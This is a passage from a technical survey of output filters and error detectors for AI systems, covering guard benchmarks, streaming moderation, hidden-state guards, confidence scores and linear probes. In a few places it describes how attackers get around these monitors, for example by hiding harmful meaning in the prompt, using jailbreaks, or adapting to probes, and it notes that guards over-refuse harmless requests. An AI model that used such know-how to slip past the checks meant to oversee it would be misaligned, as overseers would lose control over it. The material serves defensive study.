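HaloGuard 2.0 ranks first because of its results on two of the six sets, and it trails the best competitor on the other four. On WildGuardTest it misses 30% of the harmful replies. The comparison also favours it, because its developers sorted an earlier version's errors on these same six sets into types and generated new training examples for each type. They kept the test items out of the training data, but the guard is still fitted to the kinds of mistake found on these sets. They also chose its thresholds on the test sets. This seems to matter less, since choosing them on one half and scoring on the other gives an average of 83.3.

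The labels are uncertain too. When Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 errors, they attributed 19% to wrong labels and 18% to differences between their policy and the test set's, with some overlap. Papers can also use the same name for different data. On test sets called Safe-RLHF, Llama Guard 3 scores about 45 in both *HaloGuard 2.0* and *RealGuard*, but 88.7 in another paper from 2026. A one- or two-point difference between guards in separate papers therefore means very little.

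Judging replies appears harder than judging prompts. HaloGuard 1.0 scores 95.9 on the prompts in WildGuardTest, while its companion scores 71.9 on the replies. Lenin and colleagues explain that adversarial prompts are easy to flag, but harmful replies are hard to pick out from the rest. A separate multilingual version misses more harmful replies in Hindi (22.2%) than in English (4.6%).

### Policies supplied at run time

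A guard with a fixed policy is awkward for the shop, whose rules cover returns, competitors and medical advice about kettle burns. The guard must be retrained to change what it forbids. Some newer guards take the policy as part of their input, so an operator can edit the policy text and the new rule applies to the next reply.

These guards can handle fairly long policies. When a policy has 51 to 100 rules, the largest model in *AdaGuard* (2026) reaches the right verdict 88% of the time and names exactly the right rules 77% of the time. It does less well on a set of user-written rules built alongside the guard in *DynaGuard* (2025), where it catches 75% of violations. *DynaGuard* reports an F1 score of 73.1 for its best model and 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI.

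A guard can score well while ignoring the operator's policy if that policy mostly matches the rules the guard learned in training. *SingGuard* (2026) tests for this by changing the policy so that the correct verdict also changes. The models give the correct verdict in only 38% to 57% of cases when the new policy forbids something the default policy allowed, and in 68% to 76% when it permits something the default policy forbade. An operator who adds an unusual prohibition should therefore test that rule separately, because overall accuracy is weak evidence that the guard enforces it.

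Uber, for example, maintains a policy built around a list of things the assistant should handle and a list of things it should reject. An allowlist alone blocked too many legitimate requests, since nobody can list them all in advance. To draft the allowlist, the engineers had a language model analyse the assistant's code and tools. They then ran the guard in "shadow mode", observing real traffic without blocking anything, and added legitimate uses they had overlooked. Where the two lists overlapped, they settled on a single rule.

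Pal and colleagues report that, on their own test set of user and assistant turns, this approach raised accuracy from 85.7% with a generic language-model guardrail to 95.9% and cut the share of cases wrongly approved from 25.0% to 4.7%. Most of the improvement probably came from off-topic requests, where detection rose from 57.3% to 93.5%. A generic guardrail isn't given the assistant's purpose, so it has no basis for flagging medical advice from a ride-booking assistant as off-topic.

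### General models as judges

An operator can also skip the specialised guard and ask a general model whether a reply breaks the rules. This needs no training, and a capable model may understand an unusual policy better than a small guard would. Capability does not guarantee agreement with a safety test set, however. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SentGuard*, compared two general models with several guards on five sets of complete replies:

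| Judge | Average F1 | Average without the authors' own set |
|---|---|---|
| SentGuard, 4 billion parameters | 88.7 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion | 88.5 | 86.8 |
| WildGuard, 7 billion | 88.3 | 86.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.1 | 83.7 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 81.9 | 79.4 |
| Gemini-3.5-Flash | 78.7 | 76.5 |

The second column, calculated from the published scores, leaves out Yu and colleagues' own test set, and SentGuard no longer leads. The guards had learned from data much like the test sets, while the general models received no training examples, so the gap between them may reflect different ideas of what counts as harmful as much as skill. GPT-5.5, the stricter of the two general models, flagged 25% of the safe replies on one set and 29% on another when it judged replies as they grew longer.

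Since September 2026, a cheaper kind of judge called a "decision model" has become popular. Decision models such as Jev take a short description of a case and a rubric, and return a typed answer with a score instead of an essay. Husain and Saha (2026) warn in *How To Use Decision Models for Evals* that people often keep the default threshold of 0.50 without checking that it suits their task, which can greatly reduce performance. It is sensible to check the threshold of any guard that returns a score.

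### Reading the reply together with the prompt

A filter that reads only the model's reply can miss harm that depends on the question. "Yes, the second one is stronger" is helpful if the user asked about kettles, but could be dangerous if they asked about poisons. An attacker can exploit this by arranging the conversation so that the harmful meaning is in the question and the reply contains only neutral words.

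An exchange classifier reads the response together with the prompt that led to it. Anthropic uses such classifiers to protect its own models, and most of the guards in the first table also take both texts. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) provides some indirect evidence on how much the prompt helps. It reports results for fifteen guards that were given the reply without its prompt. On the Aegis 2.0 set, Shieldstral scored 81 without the prompt and 87 in other tests that included it. The largest Qwen3Guard scored 84 without the prompt and 86 with it, and Nemotron-3.5 scored 85 both ways. The tests also differed in other respects, so the prompt may account for only part of these gaps.

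A guard that also sees the prompt may judge the prompt and ignore the reply. Lenin and colleagues found this in the first version of HaloGuard 2.0. They built 332 pairs of replies. In each pair, both replies answered the same prompt, but one turned harmful partway through and the other stayed safe. The guard correctly flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of pairs, flagged both in 45.8% and flagged neither in 40.4%. It never flagged only the safe reply, which a guard that read the replies but made mistakes would sometimes do. When it flagged a harmful reply, it typically did so 40 tokens before the harm began.

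The training data explain this behaviour. Of 144,721 harmful replies, only 2.2% contained any safe text before the harm. A guard could therefore do well in training by deciding at the first word of the reply, when it had read little except the prompt. Such a guard works like an input filter but runs later, and it raises the same false alarms on harmless answers to alarming questions, which an output filter should avoid.

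The obvious remedies did not work well. Relabelling 19,033 borderline replies as safe halved the false-alarm rate, but recall, the share of harmful replies caught, fell by 17 points because the guard began to classify whole topics as safe. In another attempt, the developers added pairs of safe and harmful replies, but different models had written the safe and harmful ones. The guard then got 88% of the test pairs right but barely improved on the six public sets. Lenin and colleagues suspect that it had partly learned to recognise each model's writing style.

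For the released version, they had the same model write both replies in each pair and made about half the harmful ones start safely. They trained a copy of the guard on 106,043 such replies and averaged its weights with those of the original. This raised the average F1 score from 72.8 to 83.6 and cut false alarms by 38%, but averaging also undid some of the correction. In an earlier round of the same procedure, the trained copy caught 72.6% of the replies that turned harmful partway, while the averaged model caught 47.6%. The averaged model had a higher F1 on the public sets, so an operator who chose by F1 alone would pick the guard that misses more of these replies.

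Even a guard that properly processes both the prompt and the response covers only one exchange. Harm can build up over many turns while each answer is acceptable in its context, and detecting it requires a check that covers the whole conversation.

### Deciding on unfinished text

Chatbots show their replies as they write them. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes two options for an operator whose filter needs the complete reply. The operator can show the text immediately and withdraw it if the filter flags it, but the user may already have read or copied it. Or the operator can hold the text until the filter has finished. For a reply of 160 tokens at 40 tokens per second, the user would then wait four seconds before seeing any text.

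A streaming filter checks the reply while the model is still writing it, so it must classify incomplete text. A reply that opens with the first step for making a compound could continue as a refusal, a textbook summary or a usable procedure. *FreoStream* (2026) attributes two kinds of error to the lack of later text. The filter blocks sensitive but harmless replies, and it fails to catch harmful ones produced by jailbreaks.

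HaloGuard 2.0 calculates a probability *p* that the reply is unsafe at every token *t*. It stops the reply at the first token where

*p*(*t*) ≥ 0.975, or both *p*(*t* − 1) ≥ 0.70 and *p*(*t*) ≥ 0.70

If five tokens score 0.10, 0.72, 0.40, 0.75 and 0.81, the guard ignores the isolated 0.72 and stops at the fifth token. The first condition covers very short replies, where a single word can be the harmful answer. The multilingual version requires three high scores in a row, so it cannot flag a reply of one or two tokens. Once either version flags a reply, later low scores do not cancel the flag.

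Whatever rule the filter uses to flag harm, the user has already received the tokens between the start of the harm and the flag. Lenin and colleagues advise operators who cannot accept any leak on the most serious topics to hold back a short stretch of text before showing it.

One way to act sooner is to predict where the text is going. Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues (2026), in *Predict, Don't React*, trained a guard called StreamGuard to estimate how harmful the likely continuations are. To produce a training target for an unfinished reply, they had four language models each write four continuations. A separate safety model scored the 16 completed replies from 0 to 1, and the target was the average:

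*v* = (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*₁₆) / 16

If 12 of 16 sampled continuations are harmful (score 1) and four are harmless (score 0), the target is 0.75, even if the text so far contains nothing harmful. A reply that contains only "The" so far gets a low target because most of its continuations are harmless. Sampling happens only in training, and in use the guard produces its estimate in one pass.

In a test on 813 harmful replies, annotators had marked the sentence where the harm begins. StreamGuard stopped 92.6% of the replies by the end of that sentence, stopped 2.5% later and missed 4.9%. Qwen3Guard-Stream, which looks for the point where the text has already become unsafe, stopped 89.9% by the end of the sentence, stopped 2.2% later and missed 7.9%. Both guards wrongly flagged about 4.5% of safe replies to questions that sound alarming. Prediction seems to help a little here, although a stop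 counts as on time in this test even if the user has read nearly all of the first harmful sentence.

When the researchers used the worst of the 16 scores as the target instead of the average, on-time stops rose to 95.1% and misses fell to 3.8%, but false alarms rose from 4.5% to 6.8%.

SentGuard collects tokens in a buffer until a sentence is complete, checks the reply up to that point, and shows the sentence only if the check passes. During the check, the model writes the next sentence into the buffer. The user sees text one sentence late. If the guard detects harm only when it checks a later sentence, the user has already seen the earlier ones.

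Averaged over five test sets, SentGuard flags 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flags 7.4% of safe ones. Early detection alone doesn't show that its decisions are based on the reply, because a guard that used only the prompt would also flag harmful replies early. On one set, SentGuard flags 96% of harmful replies after the first sentence, but also 15% of safe ones. But the set that Yu and colleagues built includes safe and harmful replies to similar requests, and their averages imply that SentGuard wrongly flags only about 5% of the safe replies there, so its decisions are probably based on the reply.

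### Delay and cost

Yu and colleagues estimated the delay by replaying replies of 160 tokens, divided into 16 pieces of about ten tokens. One call to the guard took 36 milliseconds. If the model had to pause for every call, the reply would finish 16 × 36 = 576 milliseconds late. With the buffer, the guard checks one piece while the model writes the next, so only the last call delays the reply, by 36 milliseconds. This holds as long as the guard checks each piece faster than the model writes the next. At 320 tokens per second, the model writes a piece in only 31 milliseconds, and the delay grows to about 100 milliseconds.

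These figures measure when the reply ends. The reply also starts later, because the system must generate and check the whole first piece before the user sees any of it. At 40 tokens per second, the first words would appear after about 290 milliseconds instead of 25. Few people reading the reply would mind, but a voice assistant might sound slow.

A filter that scores every token has to keep pace with the model. HaloGuard 2.0 takes 23.7 milliseconds to process one token from each of 64 simultaneous replies on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. Lenin and colleagues divide this by 64 and report 0.37 milliseconds per token. That figure is useful for estimating hardware cost, but the delay for each reply is still 23.7 milliseconds per token. If a model writes faster than about 42 tokens per second, the operator has to slow the text down or show some of it unchecked. The developers expect better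 software to reduce the delay for a single reply. Kavumba and colleagues measured 2.4 to 9.5 milliseconds per decision for the guards they tested. An 8-billion-parameter model took slightly longer than the slowest of these guards to write one token.

For guards that read the complete text and give one verdict, Oblakov and colleagues measured median delays from 14 to 243 milliseconds across fifteen models, with one request at a time. Size explains only part of the range:

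| Guard | Parameters | Median delay |
|---|---|---|
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro | 0.6 billion | 14 ms |
| Shieldstral | 3 billion | 15 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 0.6 billion | 37 ms |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 billion | 63 ms |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 billion | 86 ms |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | 8 billion | 153 ms |
| Nemotron-Safety-Guard v3 | 8 billion | 243 ms |

Much of the difference comes from how many tokens a guard writes for its verdict and from the software that runs it. HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 14 milliseconds in one configuration and 33 in another. Operators should therefore measure a guard's speed on the hardware and software they will use.

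Output checks usually cost little. At HaloGuard 2.0's measured speed, one H100 could check a million replies of 160 tokens in about 16 hours, not counting the time to read the prompts. At the prices in Benchmark Heaven's *Jev-class models* (2026), a million decisions by a rented judge would cost about $40 with Jev, $240 with GPT-5.6 Luna and $590 with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Those prices come from a test of mixed decision tasks, and long replies would cost more because these services charge by the amount of text.

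### Reading the model's hidden states for harmful output

A filter can also judge the output from inside the model. *Safe Responses Matter* (Li and Zhan, 2026) presents OutGuard, a guard of this kind for models that handle both images and text. Li and Zhan object to input-side guards because a well-trained model often declines a harmful request itself or answers it with a warning. In those cases, blocking the request prevents no harm and replaces a considered answer with a stock refusal.

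OutGuard reads hidden states, the activations that each layer of the model computes for each token. To obtain training labels, Li and Zhan had five language models rate each reply and took the majority verdict. A harmful request that the model refused therefore counts as safe. For each layer, they trained a classifier that combines the hidden states *h* of the *N* output tokens into one list of numbers:

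*z* = *a*₁*h*₁ + *a*₂*h*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*h*ₙ, with *n* = *N*

The classifier learns the weights *a*, which add up to 1, so it can give more weight to the few tokens that make a reply harmful. A final step turns *z* into a score. Li and Zhan kept only the layers whose classifiers did well on validation data (18 layers in one model), and those classifiers vote on whether to block the reply.

The formula uses the hidden states of all *N* output tokens, which exist only once the model has processed the whole reply. So the method as specified can't predict harm before the reply is complete, although they describe it that way. It avoids showing harmful text but still requires the model to generate it.

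The table compares OutGuard with LoD, an earlier guard that uses hidden states to assess the request, and with a version of LoD that Li and Zhan retrained on their own labels for replies. The guarded models are LLaVA 1.6 and Qwen 3.5.

| Model and guard | Harmful replies missed | Replies labelled safe but blocked | Harmless XSTest requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, LoD | 0.3% | 62.5% | 88.4% |
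| LLaVA, LoD retrained | 9.5% | 11.2% | 70.8% |
| LLaVA, OutGuard | 5.5% | 7.5% | 58.4% |
| Qwen, LoD | 0.0% | 63.9% | 100% |
| Qwen, LoD retrained | 0.3% | 13.0% | 100% |
| Qwen, OutGuard | 1.2% | 6.3% | 63.2% |

Most of the drop from about 63% to 7% in the middle column follows from the definition of a needless refusal. In 847 of the 1,347 replies labelled safe in the full data, the model declined a harmful request or responded with a warning. An input guard that blocked every harmful request and no harmless one would block those 847 replies, or 63%. LoD's figures match this almost exactly. Whether blocking these replies counts as a mistake depends on how much the operator values the model's own refusal over a standard one.

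The last column gives a fairer test of how the guards treat harmless requests, because it covers only questions that sound dangerous but aren't, such as where to buy a can of coke. OutGuard refuses 58% of them on LLaVA and 63% on Qwen, while the other guards in the study refuse 71% to 100%. A product that refused more than half of such questions would still be hard to use.

Most of the gain on LLaVA seems to come from labelling whether the reply, rather than the request, was harmful. Retraining LoD with only this change cuts the middle column from 62.5% to 11.2%, and OutGuard's more elaborate design accounts for the remaining few points. The new labels help less on XSTest and do not help at all on Qwen.

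OutGuard takes about 0.2 seconds per decision and adds 1.4 gigabytes of memory on LLaVA. It needs access to the model's internals, so it cannot be used with models available only through an API. On unfamiliar test data, it still misses only 2% to 3% of harmful replies but blocks 21% to 26% of those labelled safe.

### False answers and harmful actions

All these filters pass the reply that gives the returns period as 60 days instead of 30. HaloGuard 2.0, for example, receives a definition of an unsafe reply as one that gives practical help in causing harm, and a wrong returns period doesn't do that. More training on harmful and harmless text would not help the filters catch this error.

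A guard that reads a written policy can partly solve this problem. The shop could add the rule "never state a returns period other than 30 days", and the guard would catch the error if it followed the new rule more reliably than the models in the *SingGuard* test did. This works for a few facts that rarely change, but it cannot cover the price of each order or the date of each delivery. To verify those, the check has to look up the record, which makes it a comparison with outside evidence.

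Output filters can also miss harmful actions. Lenin and colleagues place tool calls outside the scope of HaloGuard 2.0 unless they appear as text in the reply. Pal and colleagues say that their guards may still block the final message after an attack but do not inspect the steps before it. If the assistant sends a refund to the wrong account and then writes "Your refund is on its way", a filter that checks only that message has no evidence of the error, and the money has already been sent.

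Giving the filter the command as well would help only when the command itself looks wrong. The same command to delete a folder can be routine on a temporary copy and disastrous on the live order database. A check can distinguish the two cases only if its input includes which machine the command will run on.

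## Predicting errors from the model's activations and confidence

When the model wrote the false returns period of 60 days, it computed activations in every layer and a probability for every word. These numbers may differ between right and wrong answers, and some detectors use them to estimate whether the model is wrong on a given input. These detectors need no second sensor or source document, and many add little computation because they reuse values the model has already computed. Engineers developed most of them for image classifiers, where answers are easy to label as right or wrong.

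### Scores from the last layer

An image classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and chooses the class with the largest. The softmax function converts the logits *z* of *K* classes into probabilities that add up to 1:

*p*(*c*) = exp(*z*(*c*)) / (exp(*z*(1)) + … + exp(*z*(*K*)))

The maximum softmax probability, usually called the model's confidence, is the largest *p*(*c*). A detector rejects the answer when the confidence falls below a threshold such as 0.95.

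Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 9, 4 and 3 give the same probabilities as 5, 0 and −1, although the network responded more strongly in the first case. The energy score keeps the overall level:

*E* = −log(exp(*z*(1)) + … + exp(*z*(*K*)))

The energy *E* is −9.0 for the first set of logits and −5.0 for the second. Ordinary inputs tend to have lower energy, so a detector rejects an answer when *E* is too high.

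### Distances and boxes

Other detectors read the features, usually the activations in the layer just before the logits. For a Mahalanobis detector, engineers run the training images through the network and compute the average feature list *μ*(*c*) of each class. They also compute a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each feature varies and which features vary together. A new image with features *h* has a squared distance to each class:

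*D*²(*c*) = (*h* − *μ*(*c*))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h* − *μ*(*c*))

The detector rejects the answer if the smallest of these distances is too large. When the features vary independently, *D*² is the sum of the squared differences from the average, with each difference measured in standard deviations.

A box monitor uses ranges instead of averages. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, build one as follows:

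1. Run the labelled training images through the network and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, collect the activations of the chosen layer and group similar ones into clusters.
3. For each cluster, record the minimum and maximum of every neuron. These ranges form a box.
4. At run time, take the class the network predicts and check whether the new activations lie inside one of that class's boxes. If they lie outside all of them, reject the answer.

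The check needs only two comparisons per neuron for each box, and it never rejects an image that went into building the boxes.

Clustering matters because a single box can cover a large empty region. *Customizable Reference Runtime Monitoring of Neural Networks using Resolution Boxes* (2021) gives an example with two neurons. Four correctly classified training cases form two groups, one around (0.15, 0.11) and the other around (0.74, 0.66). Two misclassified cases lie between them, at (0.289, 0.281) and (0.389, 0.381). One box around all four correct cases would contain both mistakes, but a separate box for each group excludes them. The method also draws a box around the mistakes, so the monitor can detect activations that resemble earlier errors.

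Boxes can also cause many false alarms. If a box is built from *m* images, a new image from the same source has up to a 2/(*m* + 1) chance of falling outside a given neuron's range. With 5,000 images and 512 neurons, the chance that at least one neuron is out of range can reach about 20%. Engineers can reduce false alarms by enlarging the boxes or, as *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) describes, by allowing a set number of neurons to be out of range. Both changes also let more errors through.

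### A confident mistake

Suppose a car's classifier distinguishes pedestrians, cyclists and vehicles using two features, *W* for wheels and *L* for legs. Its logits are 2*L* for pedestrian, 3*W* for cyclist and 9 − 3*L* for vehicle. The average cyclist in the training images has *W* = 3 and *L* = 2, and each feature has a standard deviation of 0.5. The box for cyclists runs from 1.9 to 4.1 in *W* and from 0.8 to 3.2 in *L*.

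The classifier now outputs "cyclist" for a person pushing a bicycle, who counts as a pedestrian, and then for a van with a life-size photograph of a cyclist on its side.

| | Typical cyclist | Person pushing a bicycle | Van with photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features (*W*, *L*) | 3, 2 | 4, 4 | 3.1, 2.1 |
| Logits (pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle) | 4, 9, 3 | 8, 12, −3 | 4.2, 9.3, 2.7 |
| Confidence | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
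| Energy | −9.0 | −12.0 | −9.3 |
| Squared distance to the cyclist average | 0 | 20 | 0.08 |
| Cyclist box | inside | outside | inside |

For the person with the bicycle, the confidence is nearly as high as for a real cyclist, and the energy makes the answer look even safer. The distance and the box both reveal the mistake. If the features follow a bell curve, about 95% of real cyclists have a squared distance below 6. All four detectors miss the van because its features are those of a typical cyclist.

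The classifier is confident about the person with the bicycle because its last step is a weighted sum. The cyclist logit rises by 3 for every unit of *W*, even if no training image had such high wheel and leg values together. Training rewards the network for giving the right class the highest score on the training images. As Henzinger and colleagues point out, it does not teach the network to be less confident on new kinds of input.

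*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) gives a geometric reason why confidence misses so many errors. A network's 768 features can change in 768 independent directions, but a small change affects the confidence only if it has some component along one particular direction. The other 767 directions can contain signs of an error without affecting the confidence.

Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, also found that ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds many high probabilities to exactly 1, so a detector can no longer rank them. They measured the effect with AUROC, the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher score than a random wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For one network on a standard set of small photographs, switching to 64-bit arithmetic raised the AUROC from 0.859 to 0.949, a larger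 gain than many new detection methods offer.

### The plain softmax score in benchmarks

Although feature-based detectors do better in the three-class example, large comparisons mostly favour plain confidence. Jaeger and colleagues tested a range of scores on six image collections, using ordinary images, corrupted images, new varieties of known classes and entirely new classes. They measured the error rate among accepted answers, averaged over all possible thresholds. On ordinary wildlife photographs, a vision transformer (an image network with the same basic design as a language model) had an average error rate of 8.6% with the softmax score and 18.8% with the Mahalanobis distance.

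No method from the literature beat the softmax score across the whole range of tests, but the Mahalanobis distance and the largest raw logit performed best when the images came from completely unrelated classes, such as animal photographs shown to a network that reads house numbers. Three learned confidence scores did not reliably beat simple baselines, even on the kind of data their inventors had used.

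*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (2022) similarly reports that no advanced score consistently beat softmax confidence on medical images. Shin and Kim repeated the comparison in October 2026 with 19 scores, many of them newer. The table gives the average AUROC for three networks on corrupted and naturally difficult images. CANARY is Shin and Kim's own detector.

| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
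|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.854 | 0.853 | 0.832 |
| Energy | 0.774 | 0.760 | 0.675 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.423 | 0.807 | 0.776 |
| CANARY | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.841 |

On ViT-B/16, the Mahalanobis distance is worse than guessing. Shin and Kim explain that most feature distances mainly measure how clearly an image belongs to one class, which the softmax score already captures. CANARY therefore removes the 512 directions in which the features vary most. It then measures the distance from what is left to the corresponding remainders of correctly classified training images in the predicted class, and combines the result with the softmax score, which gets 70% to 95% of the weight.

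The largest improvement in the table is 0.009, but CANARY adds only about 50 microseconds per image and almost never does worse than softmax alone. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an input that is typical of the wrong class, like the van.

Ferreira and colleagues are more sceptical of output scores, which they find promising for detecting unusual inputs but apparently worse at catching actual model errors. This is compatible with the benchmarks, because the best available score can still be mediocre. With an AUROC of 0.85, the softmax score still ranks a wrong answer above a correct one in 15% of pairs.

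The conflicting results in their survey include a retest by Ferreira and others, in which several methods that had done well in the original papers did poorly. Researchers have not agreed on which layer activation-based detectors should read, since different layers work best on different data. Henzinger and colleagues chose layers near the output because these contain the most processed information, while detectors for language models often read the middle of the network. Another review, in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), also concludes that elaborate scores rarely beat the simple ones at detecting errors. For a new image classifier, it makes sense to start with the softmax score in 64-bit arithmetic and to switch only if another method is better at detecting that classifier's own mistakes.

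### Asking more than once

An ensemble is a group of networks trained separately for the same task. The training data push the networks towards the same answer on familiar inputs, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones, even if each is confident. Suppose five networks give the person with the bicycle "cyclist" probabilities of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.30 and 0.25. The average is 0.68, so a threshold of 0.95 rejects an answer that would have passed on the first network's probability alone.

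Monte Carlo dropout produces a similar effect with one network. Dropout switches off random neurons, normally only during training. Engineers can leave it on at run time, process the same image many times and average the results. Jaeger and colleagues used 50 runs. If each run took 20 milliseconds, running them one after another would take a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres. Parallel hardware can shorten the wait but does not reduce the computation.

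In tests, the method lowered the average error rate of a conventional image network from 6.2% to 5.3% on wildlife photographs and from 9.3% to 8.1% on corrupted photographs of everyday objects. Some of the gain came from better classification rather than better detection. But the method raised the average error rate of a vision transformer from 6.3% to 30.4% on tissue images that differed from its training data.

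Agreement is weaker evidence when the networks were trained on the same data, because they can make the same error. For example, all five would probably mistake the van for a cyclist.

Repeated runs are especially simple with a language model, which normally picks its words partly at random. Semantic entropy measures how much its answers disagree in meaning. The operator samples several answers to the same question, and a second model groups those that mean the same, so that "30 days" and "thirty days" count as one answer. If *q*(*i*) is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is

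*H* = −(*q*(1) ln *q*(1) + *q*(2) ln *q*(2) + …)

Suppose the shop's assistant answers "30 days" six times out of ten, "60 days" three times and "14 days" once. Then *H* is 0.90, and the software could decline to answer or look up the terms. If all ten answers agree, *H* is 0, even if they are wrong. A model that has learned "60 days" from other shops' terms may give that answer every time, so this method catches guesses better than consistent errors. The software also has to generate ten answers instead of one and group them.

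### Linear probes

A linear probe is a small classifier that needs only the activations from a single run. It takes the activations *a* from one layer of the model and computes

*p* = sigmoid(*w*·*a* + *b*), where sigmoid(*s*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*s*))

For example, let *a* = (2, −1, 0.5), *w* = (1.2, 0.4, −0.6) and *b* = −1. The weighted sum is 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.3 − 1 = 0.7, and *p* is 0.67. Real models have thousands of activations per layer, but the calculation is the same.

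To train the probe, developers run labelled examples through the model, save the activations and adjust *w* and *b* until *p* is high for one label and low for the other. The model does not change. A probe trained on labels that mark false answers predicts errors, while one trained on labels that mark dangerous requests acts as a content filter. Developers have had the most practical success with content filters.

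A language model produces a separate list of activations for every token, so the probe has to combine them. The simplest way is to average the lists, but this can hide a short harmful passage in a long prompt. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tokens give a weighted sum of +3 and the rest give −3. The average is −2.94, and *p* is 0.050, compared with 0.047 for an entirely harmless prompt. A moving average avoids this problem. It computes a score *s*(*t*) for each token and updates

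*m*(*t*) = 0.5 × *s*(*t*) + 0.5 × *m*(*t* − 1)

The final score is the highest value that *m* reaches. If the ten harmful tokens are next to each other, this is 0.95.

*Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares several ways to detect requests about biological weapons by reusing the computation of the model being guarded. The Anthropic team wanted a method that needs less computation than a separate classifier. For example, using Claude 3.5 Haiku to screen prompts for the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25% to the computation. The team trained each monitor on about 70,000 artificial prompts and tested it on jailbreaks absent from its training data.

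| Monitor | Extra computation | Detection compared with separate classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average of all tokens | 0.1% | worse than one that adds 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average | 0.1% | between those that add 2% and 9% |
| Probe after an added question about harm | 3% | between those that add 2% and 9% |
| Copy of the model's last layer, retrained | 4.25% | about equal to one that adds 25% |

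The figures for reused computation are only illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the design of its models confidential, but a probe clearly uses far less compute than a second language model. When the team used the moving-average probe or the retrained layer to choose which prompts a full-size classifier should read, compute use fell more than tenfold without a significant loss in detection.

The attackers whose prompts appear in the test set were targeting other classifiers. Someone who attacked the probe directly might find it easier to fool, and Cunningham and colleagues say developers should test this before relying on a probe.

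Google DeepMind has since deployed probes in its Gemini models to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found that probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones. Training on long prompts would have cost more than ten times as much, so they changed how the probe combines tokens. One of their designs scores every token in several learned ways and adds up the highest score from each, so a short harmful passage counts fully no matter how long the prompt is.

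The best probe was about as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash used as a classifier, at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Passing the 8% of prompts on which the probe was uncertain to Flash brought the error rate below that of either alone, although the uncertainty in these figures is large. The probes did not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapted to them.

### Probes for false answers

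Probes are less reliable at detecting falsehoods than at detecting dangerous topics. One difficulty is that wrong answers may differ from right ones in length or phrasing, and a probe can learn these differences instead of correctness. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, try to prevent this by adding the word "True" or "False" after each answer and training the probe to predict whether that word is right. Correct and wrong answers appear equally often with each word in the training data, so the length of an answer alone does not predict the label.

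They tested three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. On new questions from the trivia collection used in training, a small non-linear probe reached an AUROC of 0.69 to 0.76, compared with 0.61 to 0.71 for the best linear probe. On two other question sets, the non-linear probe scored 0.68 to 0.74 and 0.57 to 0.68. It beat a conventional probe in five of the six tests there, so the balanced labels seem to help, although the two kinds of probe also read different tokens. A score of 0.57 is barely better than guessing. Scores on the second set were low partly because the models often asked for clarification, which the automatic grading counted as a wrong answer.

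It is also unclear whether a probe adds much to the model's own confidence. *Detection Without Correction* (Roy, Misra and colleagues, 2026) studied seven models with up to 7 billion parameters. In every model above 410 million parameters, confidence detected hallucinations better than a linear probe, by as much as 0.157 in AUROC. *Legible Failures* (2026) found the opposite for errors in which a model mixes up which item in a text belongs to which. A probe trained once beat the model's confidence on all six models when the vocabulary, the surrounding text or the amount of interference changed, by an average of 0.100.

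The tasks may explain the difference. When the right answer is in the prompt, the activations can contain it even if the output is wrong, but a model that has never learned a fact may have no correct answer for a probe to find.

In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested the common argument that activations are worth reading because they contain traces of how the model reached its answer. They trained monitors to predict whether a hint from the user, or an instruction planted in a tool's result, had changed the model's answer. One monitor had access to the original computation. Others used the same model's activations from processing a paraphrase, a reformatted transcript or the same conversation with an added system prompt.

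The monitor with access to the original computation was consistently better, but it beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014 AUROC. In the test with user hints, it scored 0.96 to 0.98, while the difference between the logits of the two possible answers, which requires no training, scored 0.92 to 0.96. Access to the original computation helped more when paraphrasing the question changed the model's behaviour. In most other cases, the monitor seems to have relied on information that it could also get by having the model reread the conversation.

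### Choosing a threshold without examples of failure

All these scores need a threshold, but there are often no recorded examples of the most important failures to help set it. Engineers commonly collect scores on ordinary cases instead and choose the threshold that rejects a fixed share of them, which sets the false-alarm rate. *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on models for data in tables, uses a rate of 5% for every detector it compares.

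A method called conformal prediction turns this into a guarantee. Suppose a robot has completed *n* tasks successfully, and each run has a score that rises with the model's uncertainty. To keep the false-alarm rate at or below *α*, engineers sort the scores from lowest to highest and use the one at position

(*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up

With 99 successful runs and an *α* of 5%, the threshold is the 95th score. If the next successful run comes from the same conditions, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it exceeds the threshold at most 5% of the time. With fewer than 19 runs, the calculated position is beyond the end of the list, so no observed score can serve as a 5% threshold.

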